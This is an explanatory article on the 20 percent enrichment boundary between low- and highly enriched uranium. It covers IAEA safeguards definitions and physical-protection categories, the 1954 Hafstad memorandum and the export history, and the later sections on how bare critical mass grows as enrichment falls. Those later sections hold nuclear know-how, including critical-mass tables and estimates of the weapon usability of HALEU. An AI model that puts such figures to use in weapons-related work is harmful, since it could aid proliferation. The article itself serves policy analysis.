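# The 20 Percent Enrichment Line Between Low-Enriched and Highly Enriched Uranium

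## Uranium enrichment and where the 20 percent line applies

Uranium enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium. Most nuclear power stations need a modest increase over the natural level, and nuclear weapons need a very large one. Uranium with less than 20 percent uranium-235 is classed as low-enriched uranium (LEU), and uranium with 20 percent or more as highly enriched uranium (HEU). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear material, considers HEU usable in a nuclear explosive without further enrichment. Brown and Glaser, in *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium* (2016), traced the 20 percent limit to a 1954 US government memorandum. The limit is now used in safeguards, physical security rules and export policy.

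### Two isotopes and how plants separate them

Isotopes are atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. All uranium atoms have 92 protons, but the two main isotopes differ by three neutrons. Uranium-238 makes up about 99.3 percent of natural uranium, and the slightly lighter uranium-235 makes up about 0.7 percent. The two have almost identical chemical behavior but different nuclear behavior.

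When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus can split, a process called fission. Fission releases energy and, on average, between two and three new neutrons, any of which may split another nucleus. If each fission leads on average to at least one more, the chain reaction sustains itself.

Uranium-235 is fissile, meaning that neutrons of any speed can split it. Uranium-238 splits only when the incoming neutron is fast enough; the IAEA *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) gives an energy above one million electronvolts as an example. Fission releases fast neutrons, but many lose speed in collisions before they split anything, and uranium-238 then absorbs neutrons without splitting. Pure uranium-238 therefore cannot sustain a chain reaction in any amount. In a mixture of the two isotopes, uranium-238 absorbs neutrons released by uranium-235, and enrichment reduces this loss by lowering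 the proportion of uranium-238.

Most reactors need little enrichment because water or graphite in the core slows the neutrons, and slow neutrons are far more likely than fast ones to split uranium-235. A nuclear explosive relies on fast neutrons, so it needs much more highly enriched uranium.

Since the isotopes share their chemistry, an enrichment plant has to sort them by mass, and the masses differ by little more than 1 percent. Operators usually turn the uranium into a gas and spin it in centrifuges, which push the heavier molecules slightly towards the wall. One pass separates the isotopes very little, so the gas goes through many centrifuges in succession. The plant produces a smaller stream richer in uranium-235 and a larger stream of depleted uranium, called tails. Enrichment also refers to the resulting concentration of uranium-235, so uranium of 5 percent enrichment contains 5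 grams of uranium-235 in every 100 grams of uranium.

The industry measures enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU), which express how much sorting a plant must do to turn a given feed into a given product and tails. Urenco USA, which runs a centrifuge plant in New Mexico, is installing 700,000 SWU of new capacity and aims for more than 7 million SWU in the United States over the next decade, according to World Nuclear News' *Urenco USA marks first commercial LEU+ production* (2026).

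Critical mass is the smallest amount of a material that can sustain a chain reaction. Because this amount depends on the material's shape and surroundings, physicists compare materials by their bare critical mass, which is the mass of the smallest sphere that can sustain a chain reaction with nothing around it. Uranium's bare critical mass falls as its enrichment rises.

### The enrichment scale

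| Material | Uranium-235 by weight | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Depleted uranium | Below 0.7 percent | Tails from enrichment |
| Natural uranium | About 0.7 percent | Feed for enrichment plants, fuel for a few reactor types |
| Ordinary power reactor fuel | 3 to 5 percent | Most commercial reactors |
| LEU+ | 5 to 10 percent | Longer fuel cycles in existing reactors, some advanced designs |
| High-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) | 10 to just under 20 percent | Many advanced reactor designs, research reactors |
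| HEU | 20 percent or more | Some research reactors, naval reactors |
| Weapon-grade uranium | About 90 percent or more | Nuclear weapons, some naval reactors |

Until recently, commercial production in the West had stopped at about 5 percent for decades. In September 2025 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civil nuclear plants and material, allowed Urenco USA to enrich up to 10 percent. The company announced its first cylinder of LEU+ in November 2026, which according to World Nuclear News was the first commercial production of the material in the Western world. Existing reactors can run longer between refuellings on LEU+, and enrichers can also use it as feed for HALEU, which is enriched further. Arms Control Today's *U.S., China Expand Uranium Enrichment* (2026) reports that the US Department of Energy awarded two companies $900 million each in January 2026 to develop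 domestic HALEU production.

Arms Control Today starts the HALEU range at 5 percent enrichment and World Nuclear News starts it at 10, so uranium enriched to 8 percent is HALEU by the first definition and LEU+ by the second. Legally it is LEU either way, since everything below 20 percent is LEU. From here on, HALEU means uranium enriched to at least 10 percent but less than 20 percent.

A more consequential mistake is to confuse HEU with weapon-grade uranium, which is HEU but makes up only part of that category. According to *The Categorisation of Nuclear Material in the Context of Integrated Safeguards*, a paper on the Australian foreign ministry's website, "weapons-grade" usually means pure uranium metal at very high enrichment, from plants designed and operated for that purpose. Its enrichment is some 70 percentage points above the 20 percent legal threshold for HEU.

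### The IAEA's definitions

The IAEA defines low-enriched uranium (LEU) as enriched uranium containing less than 20 percent uranium-235 by weight, and highly enriched uranium (HEU) as enriched uranium containing 20 percent or more. It also assesses each category in relation to weapons.

HEU is a direct-use material, meaning that a state could make a nuclear explosive from it "without transmutation or further enrichment". Transmutation converts one isotope into another through nuclear reactions, as when uranium-238 in a reactor captures a neutron and becomes plutonium. Most plutonium is also direct-use material, as is uranium-233, a fissile isotope that reactors can make from thorium. All other nuclear material, including LEU, natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium, is indirect-use material and needs further processing before it can be used in an explosive.

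These classes are wide. Indirect-use material includes both natural uranium and reactor fuel enriched to 19.75 percent, and direct-use material includes uranium at both 20 and 93 percent. Chemical form does not affect the class, so HEU in a compound counts as direct-use even though someone would have to convert it to metal before using it in a weapon.

### What changes at 20 percent

The IAEA uses safeguards, a system of inspections and bookkeeping, to check that states keep civil nuclear material in peaceful use. The 20 percent line affects both how much material safeguards treat as significant and how quickly they aim to detect its loss. A "significant quantity" is the approximate amount from which the IAEA cannot exclude that someone could make a nuclear explosive. It allows for processing losses and is not the same as a critical mass. It is 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235 for HEU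 and 75 kilograms for LEU. Measured as total uranium, one significant quantity is therefore 125 kilograms at 20 percent enrichment and about 380 kilograms at 19.75 percent, roughly three times as much, although the two materials are physically almost the same.

The time a state would need to turn nuclear material into finished metal weapon components also changes abruptly at 20 percent. The IAEA estimates this conversion time at 7 to 10 days for HEU metal, 1 to 3 weeks for HEU in pure compounds such as oxide, and 3 to 12 months for uranium below 20 percent. It uses these estimates to work out how soon inspectors must be able to detect a diversion. The estimates assume that every facility the state needs already exists, that it has tested its processes, and that the non-nuclear parts of the device are ready. They exclude the time to transport the material and assemble the device.

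Inspectors no longer apply these figures mechanically in every state. Over the past two decades, the IAEA has written safeguards approaches for individual states, based on factors such as the state's fuel cycle and technical abilities. Each approach maps the plausible routes by which the state could acquire weapon material. Where no such approach exists, inspectors still rely mainly on the fixed criteria.

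The IAEA also uses a measure called "effective kilograms", which has no threshold at 20 percent. For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, the Agency multiplies the weight by the square of the enrichment. A hundred kilograms comes to 0.25 effective kilograms at 5 percent enrichment, 3.9 at 19.75 percent, 4 at 20 percent and 81 at 90 percent. The measure helps determine whether a site counts as a full nuclear facility or a minor location. The Agency could therefore grade uranium smoothly where it wanted to, so the jump at 20 percent in its other accounts is a choice.

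Safeguards are there to catch a government diverting its own material. Physical protection, the guards, barriers and alarms around a site, is there to stop thieves and saboteurs, and here the line carries even more weight. The IAEA recommends three categories of protection, of which Category I is the strictest; the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Appendix M to Part 110*, a part of the US export rules, reproduces them. For fresh uranium fuel they work as follows:

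| Enrichment | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent or more | 5 kg of uranium-235 or more | Over 1 kg, under 5 kg | Over 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| 10 to under 20 percent | None | 10 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 10 kg |
| Above natural, under 10 percent | None | None | 10 kg or more |

According to Brown and Glaser, the early research reactors that American firms sold abroad typically held 20 to 30 kilograms of uranium at 20 percent. Thirty kilograms of fresh fuel at that enrichment contains 6 kilograms of uranium-235 and belongs in Category I. Lowering the enrichment to 19.75 percent reduces the uranium-235 only to 5.9 kilograms but moves the fuel down two levels, to Category III. No quantity of LEU can reach Category I. Even a tonne of uranium at 19.75 percent, which contains nearly 200 kilograms of uranium-235, remains in Category II.

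Regulators have begun to doubt that Category II protection is adequate for this material. In *Modernizing Security Requirements*, a proposed rule published in June 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission notes that its Category II requirements date from 1979. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it ordered extra measures at fuel plants holding Category I and Category III quantities, but developed none specific to Category II, because only non-power reactors then held such amounts and it dealt with those by letter. With HALEU fuel on the way, it proposes that sites should be able to delay a bulk theft and should detect theft promptly, a change from the present standard of "early" detection. Existing licensees who comply with the current rules would not have to change their programmes. The rest of the proposal mostly loosens security requirements. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *US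 Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes*, called the HALEU provision a "bright spot" in a rule it otherwise criticised.

Export policy applies the line to equipment as well as to uranium. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is an association of states that coordinate their nuclear exports. Under its *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023), a member selling an enrichment plant should seek a legally binding promise that the buyer will not use it to produce uranium above 20 percent. The promise should also cover any other plant that incorporates the equipment or builds on the technology. Suppliers should try to design the plant so that it cannot exceed 20 percent, as far as practicable. These are recommendations, and a determined buyer could break the promise. The IAEA classifies uranium at exactly 20 percent as HEU, but the suppliers' limit allows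 it.

US law requires additional findings for HEU exports to research reactors that it does not require for LEU. All nuclear fuel exports must meet general conditions on safeguards, physical security and peaceful use. If HEU is going to a research reactor as fuel or as a target for irradiation, the NRC must also find that no alternative below 20 percent can be used in that reactor, that the recipient has promised to switch once one can, and that the US government is actively developing one. The eCFR's *Export licensing criteria*, the online text of the federal rule, says an alternative "can be used" when the Department of Energy's programme has qualified it and it permits the large majority of the reactor's experiments and isotope production without a large percentage increase in operating cost. The rule makes a separate provision for some exports of HEU for medical isotopes.

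Designers specify 19.75 percent enrichment for many fuels for research reactors and advanced reactors. This leaves a quarter of a percentage point below the 20 percent line for measurement error and manufacturing variation, so every batch stays legally LEU.

### Two questions for one number

People who cite the 20 percent line usually want to know either whether uranium can be used in a weapon as it is or how far its holder is from having uranium that can.

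Under the IAEA's definitions, uranium is usable in a nuclear explosive only if it is enriched to 20 percent or more. Not all experts accept that boundary. Arms Control Today reports that some believe uranium enriched to just 12 percent could be used in an explosive, though with much greater technical difficulty and far more material than weapon-grade uranium would require. Brown and Glaser point out that the 1954 American analysis is not entirely consistent with the claim that uranium below 20 percent needs further enrichment first. Still, usability is a property of the material, so the enrichment level is at least the right kind of evidence for judging it.

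How close a holder of uranium is to a weapon depends on how much uranium it has, how much of the separative work is already done, and what enrichment capacity is available to do the rest. Classifying the uranium as LEU gives almost no information about any of these. For example, a university with a few kilograms of reactor fuel at 19.75 percent and no centrifuges is a long way from a weapon, while a government with many tonnes of uranium at 5 percent and a large enrichment plant may be quite close, even though both hold only LEU.

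## How the line was set in 1954 and became a rule

The American official who first proposed 20 percent as an export limit, in 1954, also wanted to limit how much of the uranium each country could hold, because he did not think a limit on enrichment alone made it safe to export. The United States let the quantity limit lapse within a few years and dropped the enrichment limit too in 1958. Regulators later went back to the 20 percent figure, but without a limit on quantity.

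### Atoms for Peace

In December 1953 President Eisenhower told the United Nations General Assembly that the nuclear powers should give uranium and other fissionable material from their stockpiles to an international agency for peaceful use. The proposal became known as Atoms for Peace. It was a sharp change of policy, because the previous administration had tried to keep atomic weapons an American monopoly for as long as possible.

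Brown and Glaser describe mixed motives. The administration wanted to calm public fear of the atom at home and to show other countries a peaceful side of American nuclear policy. Eisenhower also believed that the United States could spare the material more easily than the Soviet Union could, so matching donations might slow the Soviet weapons programme. There was also a commercial motive. A country that wanted nuclear power would start with a research reactor, a small reactor that supplies neutrons for experiments, and the firm that sold it would be well placed to sell power stations later.

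Soviet officials objected that reactors would spread the means to make weapons. In Geneva in May 1954, Foreign Minister Molotov told Secretary of State Dulles that more power reactors would mean more fissile material.

In August 1954 the National Security Council, the president's advisory body on foreign and defence policy, issued directive NSC 5431. It recommended helping other countries build research reactors, under agreements of the kind that year's Atomic Energy Act allowed, and supplying the fuel, so long as it was "of less than weapons grade".

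Nobody had officially decided what that meant. American research reactors commonly ran on uranium enriched to 93 percent, which was clearly too high, but there was no agreed figure below which a fuel would be acceptable. The job of finding one went to Lawrence Hafstad, director of reactor development at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency that then ran both the weapons programme and civil nuclear work. He gave his answer in *Research Reactors for Foreign Application* (1954), a secret draft report to the agency's general manager.

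### A limit on enrichment and a limit on quantity

Hafstad began with the strictest definition he could think of, excluding any uranium that could explode under any circumstances. Estimates put the theoretical minimum at about 5 percent enrichment, assuming an infinite amount of material. He added that any working reactor can in principle run out of control and so might conceivably serve as a crude weapon. Taken literally, this test would have ruled out the whole export programme.

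He therefore asked what could make a practical weapon. According to information from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed American nuclear weapons, uranium enriched to 10 percent could not, but "no definite upper limit can be set". Ten percent seemed safely low, though Los Alamos had not found the enrichment at which uranium becomes usable in a weapon.

Hafstad turned this into a two-part rule. Uranium enriched up to 10 percent was not of weapons quality in any amount. Uranium between 10 and 20 percent had no "weapons significance" as long as the total held by any one country stayed below a cap. The cap fell as enrichment rose, and at 20 percent it was about 31 kilograms of uranium, containing roughly 6 kilograms of uranium-235.

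Brown and Glaser write that the cap was meant to keep any foreign country from receiving enough material for even one small nuclear explosive. Hafstad set the threshold at an explosion of one kiloton, far below the 15 to 20 kilotons of the first atomic weapons but far above any conventional bomb. He admitted that a country holding the full permitted amount might in theory make one weapon of that size, but he relied on the technical difficulty of doing so, which he thought would take "the utmost ingenuity".

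Hafstad's limit was still much stricter than present practice. Measured in uranium-235, the IAEA's significant quantity for HEU is about four times what Hafstad would have let a country hold at 20 percent, and its figure for LEU is about twelve times. The comparison is loose because the IAEA's figures allow for processing losses and Hafstad's did not, but those losses can't explain the whole gap.

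Above 10 percent, then, Hafstad's rule depended on quantity for its safety. Nothing in the advice from Los Alamos picked out 20 percent.

### Why Hafstad went to 20 percent

A 10 percent limit would have been simpler because it would have required no cap and no tracking of each country's holdings. Hafstad chose a higher limit because of how 10 percent would have affected the reactors.

Scientists use a research reactor for its neutrons, and they care most about the neutron flux, the number of neutrons passing through a given area each second. Lowering the enrichment adds uranium-238, which absorbs neutrons. To make up for the loss, the designer has to put more uranium-235 into the core and then run the reactor at higher power to maintain the flux. Higher power requires more cooling and costs more.

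Hafstad estimated that going from 93 percent down to 20 percent would require only 20 to 25 percent more uranium-235. Below 20 percent the requirement climbed steeply in most designs, and at 10 percent a reactor might need two or three times as much as at 93. For a high-flux reactor this would have been a significant expense. His estimates for three existing American reactors were as follows:

| Reactor | Power | Uranium-235 in the existing core | Uranium-235 with 20 percent fuel |
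|---|---|---|---|
| Materials Testing Reactor | 30 megawatts | 4.6 kg | 5.75 kg |
| Bulk Shielding Facility, a "swimming pool" reactor | 100 kilowatts | 2.4 kg | 3.0 kg |
| CP-5, a heavy-water reactor | 1 megawatt | 1.15 kg | 1.4 kg |

The drop in performance was also modest. At the same power, the Materials Testing Reactor's average flux would have been about a seventh lower.

Not every reactor needed 20 percent. In a water boiler, a small reactor fueled by a uranium salt dissolved in water, the operator can compensate for lower enrichment by making the solution stronger. By Hafstad's figures, a 50-kilowatt water boiler would work at 10 percent with almost the same amount of uranium-235 as before. Twenty percent was attractive for the larger reactors, which had solid fuel and high flux.

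Lower enrichment would also make solid fuel bulkier. American fuel plates were mostly aluminium with a little uranium. If manufacturers switched to uranium enriched to 10 to 20 percent but kept the same alloy, the fuel would take up five to ten times the volume. To avoid this, they would have to pack uranium more densely into each plate, but the usual cast alloys had not worked well above about a quarter uranium by weight. Sintered uranium oxide and aluminium looked more promising in limited tests.

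No American reactor was running on fuel in this range at the time, so all of this analysis was preliminary. Tests soon supported it. According to Brown and Glaser, the physicist Alvin Weinberg reported at a conference in Geneva in August 1955 that sample fuel elements enriched to 20 percent, of the type meant for foreign customers, had been tested in two American reactors.

Brown and Glaser conclude that the AEC chose 20 percent to limit the harm to reactor cost and performance, and used the cap to offset the extra proliferation risk. Hafstad's reasoning supports this conclusion. He wrote that supplying limited quantities at up to 20 percent would be "advantageous", and all the advantages he listed were for reactors.

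### How the cap failed

Hafstad planned for a small programme. He asked for 100 kilograms of uranium-235, which he thought would be enough to start between three and perhaps fifty research facilities. He assumed that many of them would be training reactors of very low power or laboratory assemblies that produce almost no power. Most of the uranium could probably be supplied at 10 percent enrichment or less if necessary, in which case the cap would seldom matter.

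By his own figures, a Materials Testing Reactor redesigned for 20 percent fuel would hold 5.75 kilograms of uranium-235, which comes to about 29 kilograms of uranium. A country that bought one such reactor would have used nearly its whole allowance on the first load of fuel.

The AEC still seems to have written the cap into its early agreements. The American agreement with Israel of July 1955, published in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement for co-operation concerning civil uses of atomic energy* (1955), limited Israel to 6 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to at most 20 percent. At 20 percent, that is 30 kilograms of uranium, one kilogram less than Hafstad's figure. The text gives no reason for the number, but it is close enough to Hafstad's that he is the likely source.

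The same clause let Israel exceed the limit by whatever amount the AEC thought necessary to keep a reactor running while used fuel cooled on site or new fuel was on its way. Two years later, in a joint progress report to the National Security Council, the State Department and AEC (1957) estimated that such "pipe-line" provisions tripled the amounts stated in the agreements. By that estimate, a limit of 6 kilograms allowed about 18. Some of the extra would have been in transit or in intensely radioactive spent fuel, which made it less useful to a government considering diverting it, but the cap was supposed to cover everything a country held.

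Customers also wanted bigger reactors than Hafstad had expected. American firms sold smaller versions of the Materials Testing Reactor abroad, several of them running at 5 megawatts. A typical core contained 20 to 30 kilograms of uranium, which brought a country close to the cap. The first delivery of replacement fuel would put the country over the cap, because the spent fuel would still be on site. Brazil's reactor of this kind started up in 1957 and Denmark's in 1958. Brown and Glaser name West Germany and Japan as countries that would quickly exceed the limit because they had several projects under way early on. By early 1957 West German buyers had ordered American reactors for Munich, Frankfurt and Hamburg, among other places.

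Supply grew just as fast. In February 1956 Eisenhower made 20,000 kilograms of uranium-235 available for use abroad, two hundred times the amount Hafstad had requested less than two years earlier.

Meanwhile officials had begun to describe the rule without the cap on quantity. In the summary of his report, Hafstad himself referred to a determination that uranium at 20 percent or less "is considered not of weapons quality", and he only later said that between 10 and 20 percent this held for limited amounts. The State Department and AEC also left out the cap in 1957, less than three years after the original judgement, when they explained that uranium for foreign distribution was not of weapons quality because it was limited to 20 percent enrichment.

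### The export of highly enriched uranium

The 1957 report already mentioned exceptions to the 20 percent limit, for gram quantities used in research and for limited amounts of fuel for materials testing reactors. In 1958, according to Brown and Glaser, the United States dropped the limit for foreign research reactors altogether and began to export weapon-grade uranium.

The Council's executive secretary circulated the next annual report, which covers the year to June 1959, in *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*. By then most negotiations concerned changes to existing agreements, and the trend was toward offering more material at higher enrichment. Seventeen American research reactors were operating overseas and sixteen more were under construction.

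The United States could not have kept Hafstad's cap after this change, because it would have limited each country to about 2 kilograms of weapon-grade fuel, too little to run any research reactor in the megawatt range. Without the cap, HEU became the standard fuel for reactors that the United States supplied, and most of those already running on 20 percent fuel switched to HEU.

The quantities rose quickly. By mid-1959 the United States had distributed 286 kilograms of uranium-235 overseas for all peaceful purposes. In 1967 alone it exported almost 2.7 tonnes of HEU for research and test reactors, and by 1978 the total had reached almost 18 tonnes. If most of that was weapon-grade, it amounts to more than 600 significant quantities by the IAEA's present measure.

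The exporters now had to rely on promises and inspections. Under the 1955 agreement, for example, Israel leased its fuel and agreed to return it after use, keep operating records, admit American observers on request and use nothing it received for military purposes. These obligations were real, but a cap works even if the government holding the material breaks its word, because it does not have enough for a weapon. The inspections were also untested when the limits began to loosen. In 1957 the State Department and AEC acknowledged that the United States had not yet carried out any under its bilateral agreements, though they added that it had not yet sent a sizeable quantity of enriched material to any one country. Lay reported that reactor inspections had started by 1959.

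### How 20 percent came back without the cap

While HEU was going abroad by the tonne, the AEC was reconsidering how to protect nuclear material inside the United States. In the mid-1960s it organised a study to give its accounting and security requirements a technical basis, according to five nuclear scientists and engineers writing in *Science* (Kemp, Lyman and colleagues, 2024).

In August 1966 the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, convened a panel of outside advisers to independently review safeguards on material used at home and sent abroad (Lumb, 1967, *AEC Safeguards Committee Activities*). The panel reported in March 1967, and Congress later reprinted its report in a volume of hearings, *AEC Omnibus Legislation* (1969).

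This work eventually led to security rules for American companies and laboratories, and the rules exempted uranium below 20 percent in any quantity. Hafstad had also used the words "in any amount", but only for uranium up to 10 percent. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, later found that about 600 organisations had permission to hold special nuclear material, the American legal term for plutonium and enriched uranium. Only 95 of them had to follow the AEC's protection requirements. The rest held small amounts, or material that the AEC did not consider strategically important, and only had to give it normal protection.

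The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the AEC's licensing work, confirmed the 20 percent line. Kemp and colleagues write that its 1979 rule on physical protection set this as the lowest enrichment at which the commission considered uranium usable in weapons. The rule still used quantity to grade uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent, but security rules of this kind do not limit how much a country may accumulate.

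The figure came into international use through the IAEA's definitions. Brown and Glaser quote a 1980 report from the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, an IAEA-led study of proliferation risks, that recommended fuel of 20 percent or less for research reactors. The report described this level as "internationally recognized to be a fully adequate isotopic barrier" to use in weapons.

Hafstad had made a much weaker claim. He thought a weapon from 20 percent uranium would be extremely hard to make, and he proposed limiting how much of the material countries had in case he was wrong. The international study kept the 20 percent figure but dropped the limit on quantity. The United States did the same in 1978, when it began converting research reactors from HEU back to LEU. Brown and Glaser found that nobody considered reviving the limit.

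The IAEA tightened the line slightly. Hafstad would have allowed uranium enriched to exactly 20 percent, and reactors sold abroad in the 1950s used it, but the IAEA's definition classifies that fuel as HEU.

### What is still secret or unexplained

The AEC had been advised since 1954 that uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent could matter for weapons if there was enough of it. Kemp and colleagues write that it is unclear why the AEC, and later the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, issued rules that appear to disregard this advice, because the details remain classified.

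Little in the public record suggests that the 1960s study found technical evidence that the earlier judgement was too cautious. J. Carson Mark, who until 1973 led the Los Alamos division responsible for weapon design, told Congress in 1984 that uranium was usable in weapons down to 10 percent. This is only one man's testimony, but he was in charge of the relevant work when the AEC made its study and would presumably have known if the laboratory's scientists had changed their minds.

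Kemp and colleagues think it more likely that the material seemed unimportant. Almost nobody used uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent except in research reactors. One reactor held too little for a practical weapon, in their view, and regulators considered it implausible that thieves would rob several at once. If that was the reasoning, the AEC was still relying on quantities being small, as Hafstad had, but it assumed they would be, whereas he had wanted to enforce it. The AEC may also have been more relaxed because it was thinking of thieves and not foreign governments, which have more time and better laboratories. That would explain the American security rules, but not the IAEA's definitions, which apply to states.

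Plutonium may have been another reason. Officials were already worried about it in 1957, when the State Department and AEC wrote that material produced inside exported reactors was at least as important a control problem as the fuel sent to them. According to Kemp and colleagues, the AEC's view of safeguards in the 1960s came from a panel of industry representatives who expected the world to run on plutonium-fuelled reactors. Uranium at 15 or 20 percent would have looked like a minor risk beside large flows of plutonium, which is much more attractive to a weapon maker. However, in 1967 Lumb called the membership of what appears to be the same panel "extremely well balanced", so the panel's independence is open to dispute.

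The plutonium economy never developed, because uranium was more plentiful than forecasters had expected and much cheaper to use, but the exemption stayed in the rules. Kemp and colleagues now want experts from the weapons laboratories to review it. Based on the public evidence, they would set the limit at 10 to 12 percent.

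## How critical mass grows as enrichment falls

Los Alamos gave Hafstad no technical reason to choose 20 percent, and critical mass does not provide one either. It rises gradually as enrichment falls, with no unusual change at 20 percent. Low enrichment is still a real obstacle to making a weapon, because uranium at 19.75 percent has a bare critical mass of about 780 kilograms, some fifteen times that of weapon-grade uranium.

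### Why a sphere has to reach a certain size

Each fission of uranium-235 releases about two and a half neutrons on average, and only one of them has to split another nucleus to keep the chain reaction going. The sphere can therefore lose about one and a half neutrons per fission, either through its surface or to nuclei that absorb them without splitting.

A larger sphere loses a smaller share of its neutrons, because fission produces them throughout the volume but they escape only through the surface, and volume grows faster than surface as the sphere gets bigger. A thin slab loses neutrons more easily than a sphere, which has the least surface for its mass, as the National Research Council's *Nuclear Criticality* (1996) explains. For pure uranium-235, neutron production and loss balance at about 50 kilograms, according to Schaper's *Highly Enriched Uranium, a Dangerous Substance that Should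 Be Eliminated* (2013).

Neutrons rarely fly straight out of the uranium because they bounce from nucleus to nucleus. *An elementary method to determine the critical mass of a sphere* (Lamoreaux, 2025) treats this movement as a random walk. Distance from the starting point grows only as the square root of the path length, so a neutron that travels four times as far ends up, on average, only twice as far from where it began.

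### What uranium-238 does to the balance

Suppose uranium-238 replaces half the nuclei in a sphere of pure uranium-235, and assume for now that it deflects neutrons but never absorbs them or splits. A neutron then meets half as many uranium-235 nuclei per centimetre, so it needs a path twice as long to have the same chance of causing a fission. Because the neutron follows a random walk, doubling its path takes it only about 1.4 times as far from its starting point. The sphere must be about 1.4 times as wide, which makes it about 2.8 times as heavy. Half of that weight is uranium-235, so the sphere needs about 1.4 times as much uranium-235 as the pure one.

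This rough estimate shows that diluting uranium-235 raises the amount needed for a critical mass even if the other isotope doesn't hinder the chain reaction. Real uranium-238 differs from this imaginary version in three ways, one that helps the chain reaction and two that hinder it.

Uranium-238 contributes a little to the chain reaction because it can split when a fast enough neutron hits it. With the average values that Lamoreaux uses, nearly one in five collisions with a uranium-235 nucleus causes a fission, compared with about one in thirty for uranium-238. Replacing uranium-235 with uranium-238 therefore lowers the number of fissions per collision, though not to zero.

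Uranium-238 hinders the chain reaction by capturing neutrons and by slowing them down. Lamoreaux puts the energy needed to split uranium-238 at about 1.5 million electronvolts. Fission neutrons start with an average of one to two million, so a little slowing pushes many of them below the threshold. A neutron that bounces off a uranium nucleus loses less than 1 percent of its energy, because the nucleus is much heavier. But in a sphere of uranium near 20 percent enrichment, Lamoreaux expects about fifteen such bounces, which would lower the average energy by about 14 percent. He estimates that this would cut the fission rate in uranium-238 by roughly a fifth. Some other collisions, in which the nucleus keeps part of the neutron's energy, slow the neutron much more. Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, list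 this kind of scattering and capture among the effects that increase with the share of uranium-238.

Slowing the neutrons would help if they slowed enough, as they do in a power reactor. Hydrogen nuclei in the reactor's water weigh about as much as a neutron, so each collision takes away a large part of the neutron's energy. In solid uranium, many neutrons become too slow to split uranium-238 but are still much too fast to benefit from the high fission rate that slow neutrons cause in uranium-235.

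A more dilute sphere has to be larger, and in a larger sphere each neutron makes more collisions before it can escape. The extra collisions slow the neutrons further and lead to more of them being captured, so the sphere has to be larger still. At a low enough enrichment, no sphere is large enough, because uranium nuclei would absorb too many neutrons even if none escaped.

### The calculated masses

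*On the Proliferation Potential of Uranium Fuel for Research Reactors* (Glaser, 2006) gives the most useful figures for testing the 20 percent line. Glaser calculated them with a computer code that follows simulated neutrons one at a time and picks the outcome of each collision at random, using measured probabilities. The figures are for solid spheres of uranium metal at room temperature, with nothing around them, that contain only uranium-235 and uranium-238. The last column gives the mass of uranium-235, which is the total mass multiplied by the enrichment.

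| Enrichment | Bare critical mass | Diameter of the sphere | Uranium-235 it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 percent | 53 kg | 17.5 cm | 50 kg |
| 70 percent | 87 kg | 20.6 cm | 61 kg |
| 45 percent | 185 kg | 26.5 cm | 83 kg |
| 30 percent | 367 kg | 33.3 cm | 110 kg |
| 19.75 percent | 782 kg | 42.8 cm | 154 kg |
| 15 percent | 1,351 kg | 51.4 cm | 203 kg |

Glaser calls the critical mass at 10 percent enrichment "very large" but gives no number. He finds that no bare critical mass exists at 6 percent and below.

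As enrichment falls from 93 to 19.75 percent, the total critical mass rises almost fifteenfold, from 53 to 782 kilograms. The uranium-235 in it rises only about threefold, from 50 to 154 kilograms. Most of the added weight is uranium-238, which goes from under 4 kilograms to about 628. The fifteenfold figure measures how much more metal someone would have to obtain and handle, while the threefold figure better reflects the difference in the valuable ingredient. Quoting only one of them can make 19.75 percent fuel seem much safer or much more dangerous than the other would suggest.

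The diameter grows least, by a factor of about 2.4. The larger sphere has only about 40 percent as much surface per kilogram, so a smaller share of the neutrons from fission escapes. This compensates for the fissions lost to dilution.

Critical mass figures are less certain for low enrichment than for high enrichment, and Lamoreaux notes that published values at low enrichment vary widely. Real enriched uranium also contains a little uranium-234, which enrichment concentrates along with uranium-235 and which absorbs some neutrons. He estimates that this adds a few percent to the critical mass of highly enriched material. Neither problem changes the general shape of the curve.

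### Is there a break at 20 percent?

Critical mass rises at every step in the table, so its size alone can't show whether 20 percent is a natural boundary. A better test is whether it rises at a different rate above and below 20 percent for the same proportional drop in enrichment.

Mathematicians describe this with a power law. If the mass varied as enrichment to the power -1, halving the enrichment would double the mass and the uranium-235 content would stay the same. At a power of -2, halving the enrichment would quadruple the mass and double the uranium-235 content. The imaginary sphere in which uranium-238 only deflects neutrons follows a power of -1.5. To find the actual power between two neighboring points, one divides the logarithm of the ratio of their masses by the logarithm of the ratio of their enrichments. Glaser's figures give these results:

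| Interval | Power of enrichment |
|---|---|
| 93 to 70 percent | -1.7 |
| 70 to 45 percent | -1.7 |
| 45 to 30 percent | -1.7 |
| 30 to 19.75 percent | -1.8 |
| 19.75 to 15 percent | -2.0 |

The power hardly changes down to 30 percent enrichment. The curve then steepens steadily and continues to do so below 20 percent, as one would expect if the critical mass approaches infinity somewhere near 6 percent.

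The largest change in the table, from -1.8 to -2.0, doesn't support the line, because it falls at 19.75 percent only as a result of Glaser choosing to calculate a point there. Each power is an average over an interval, so a smooth curve that is getting steeper will always appear to change where one interval meets the next. If he had used 22 percent instead, the change would have appeared there.

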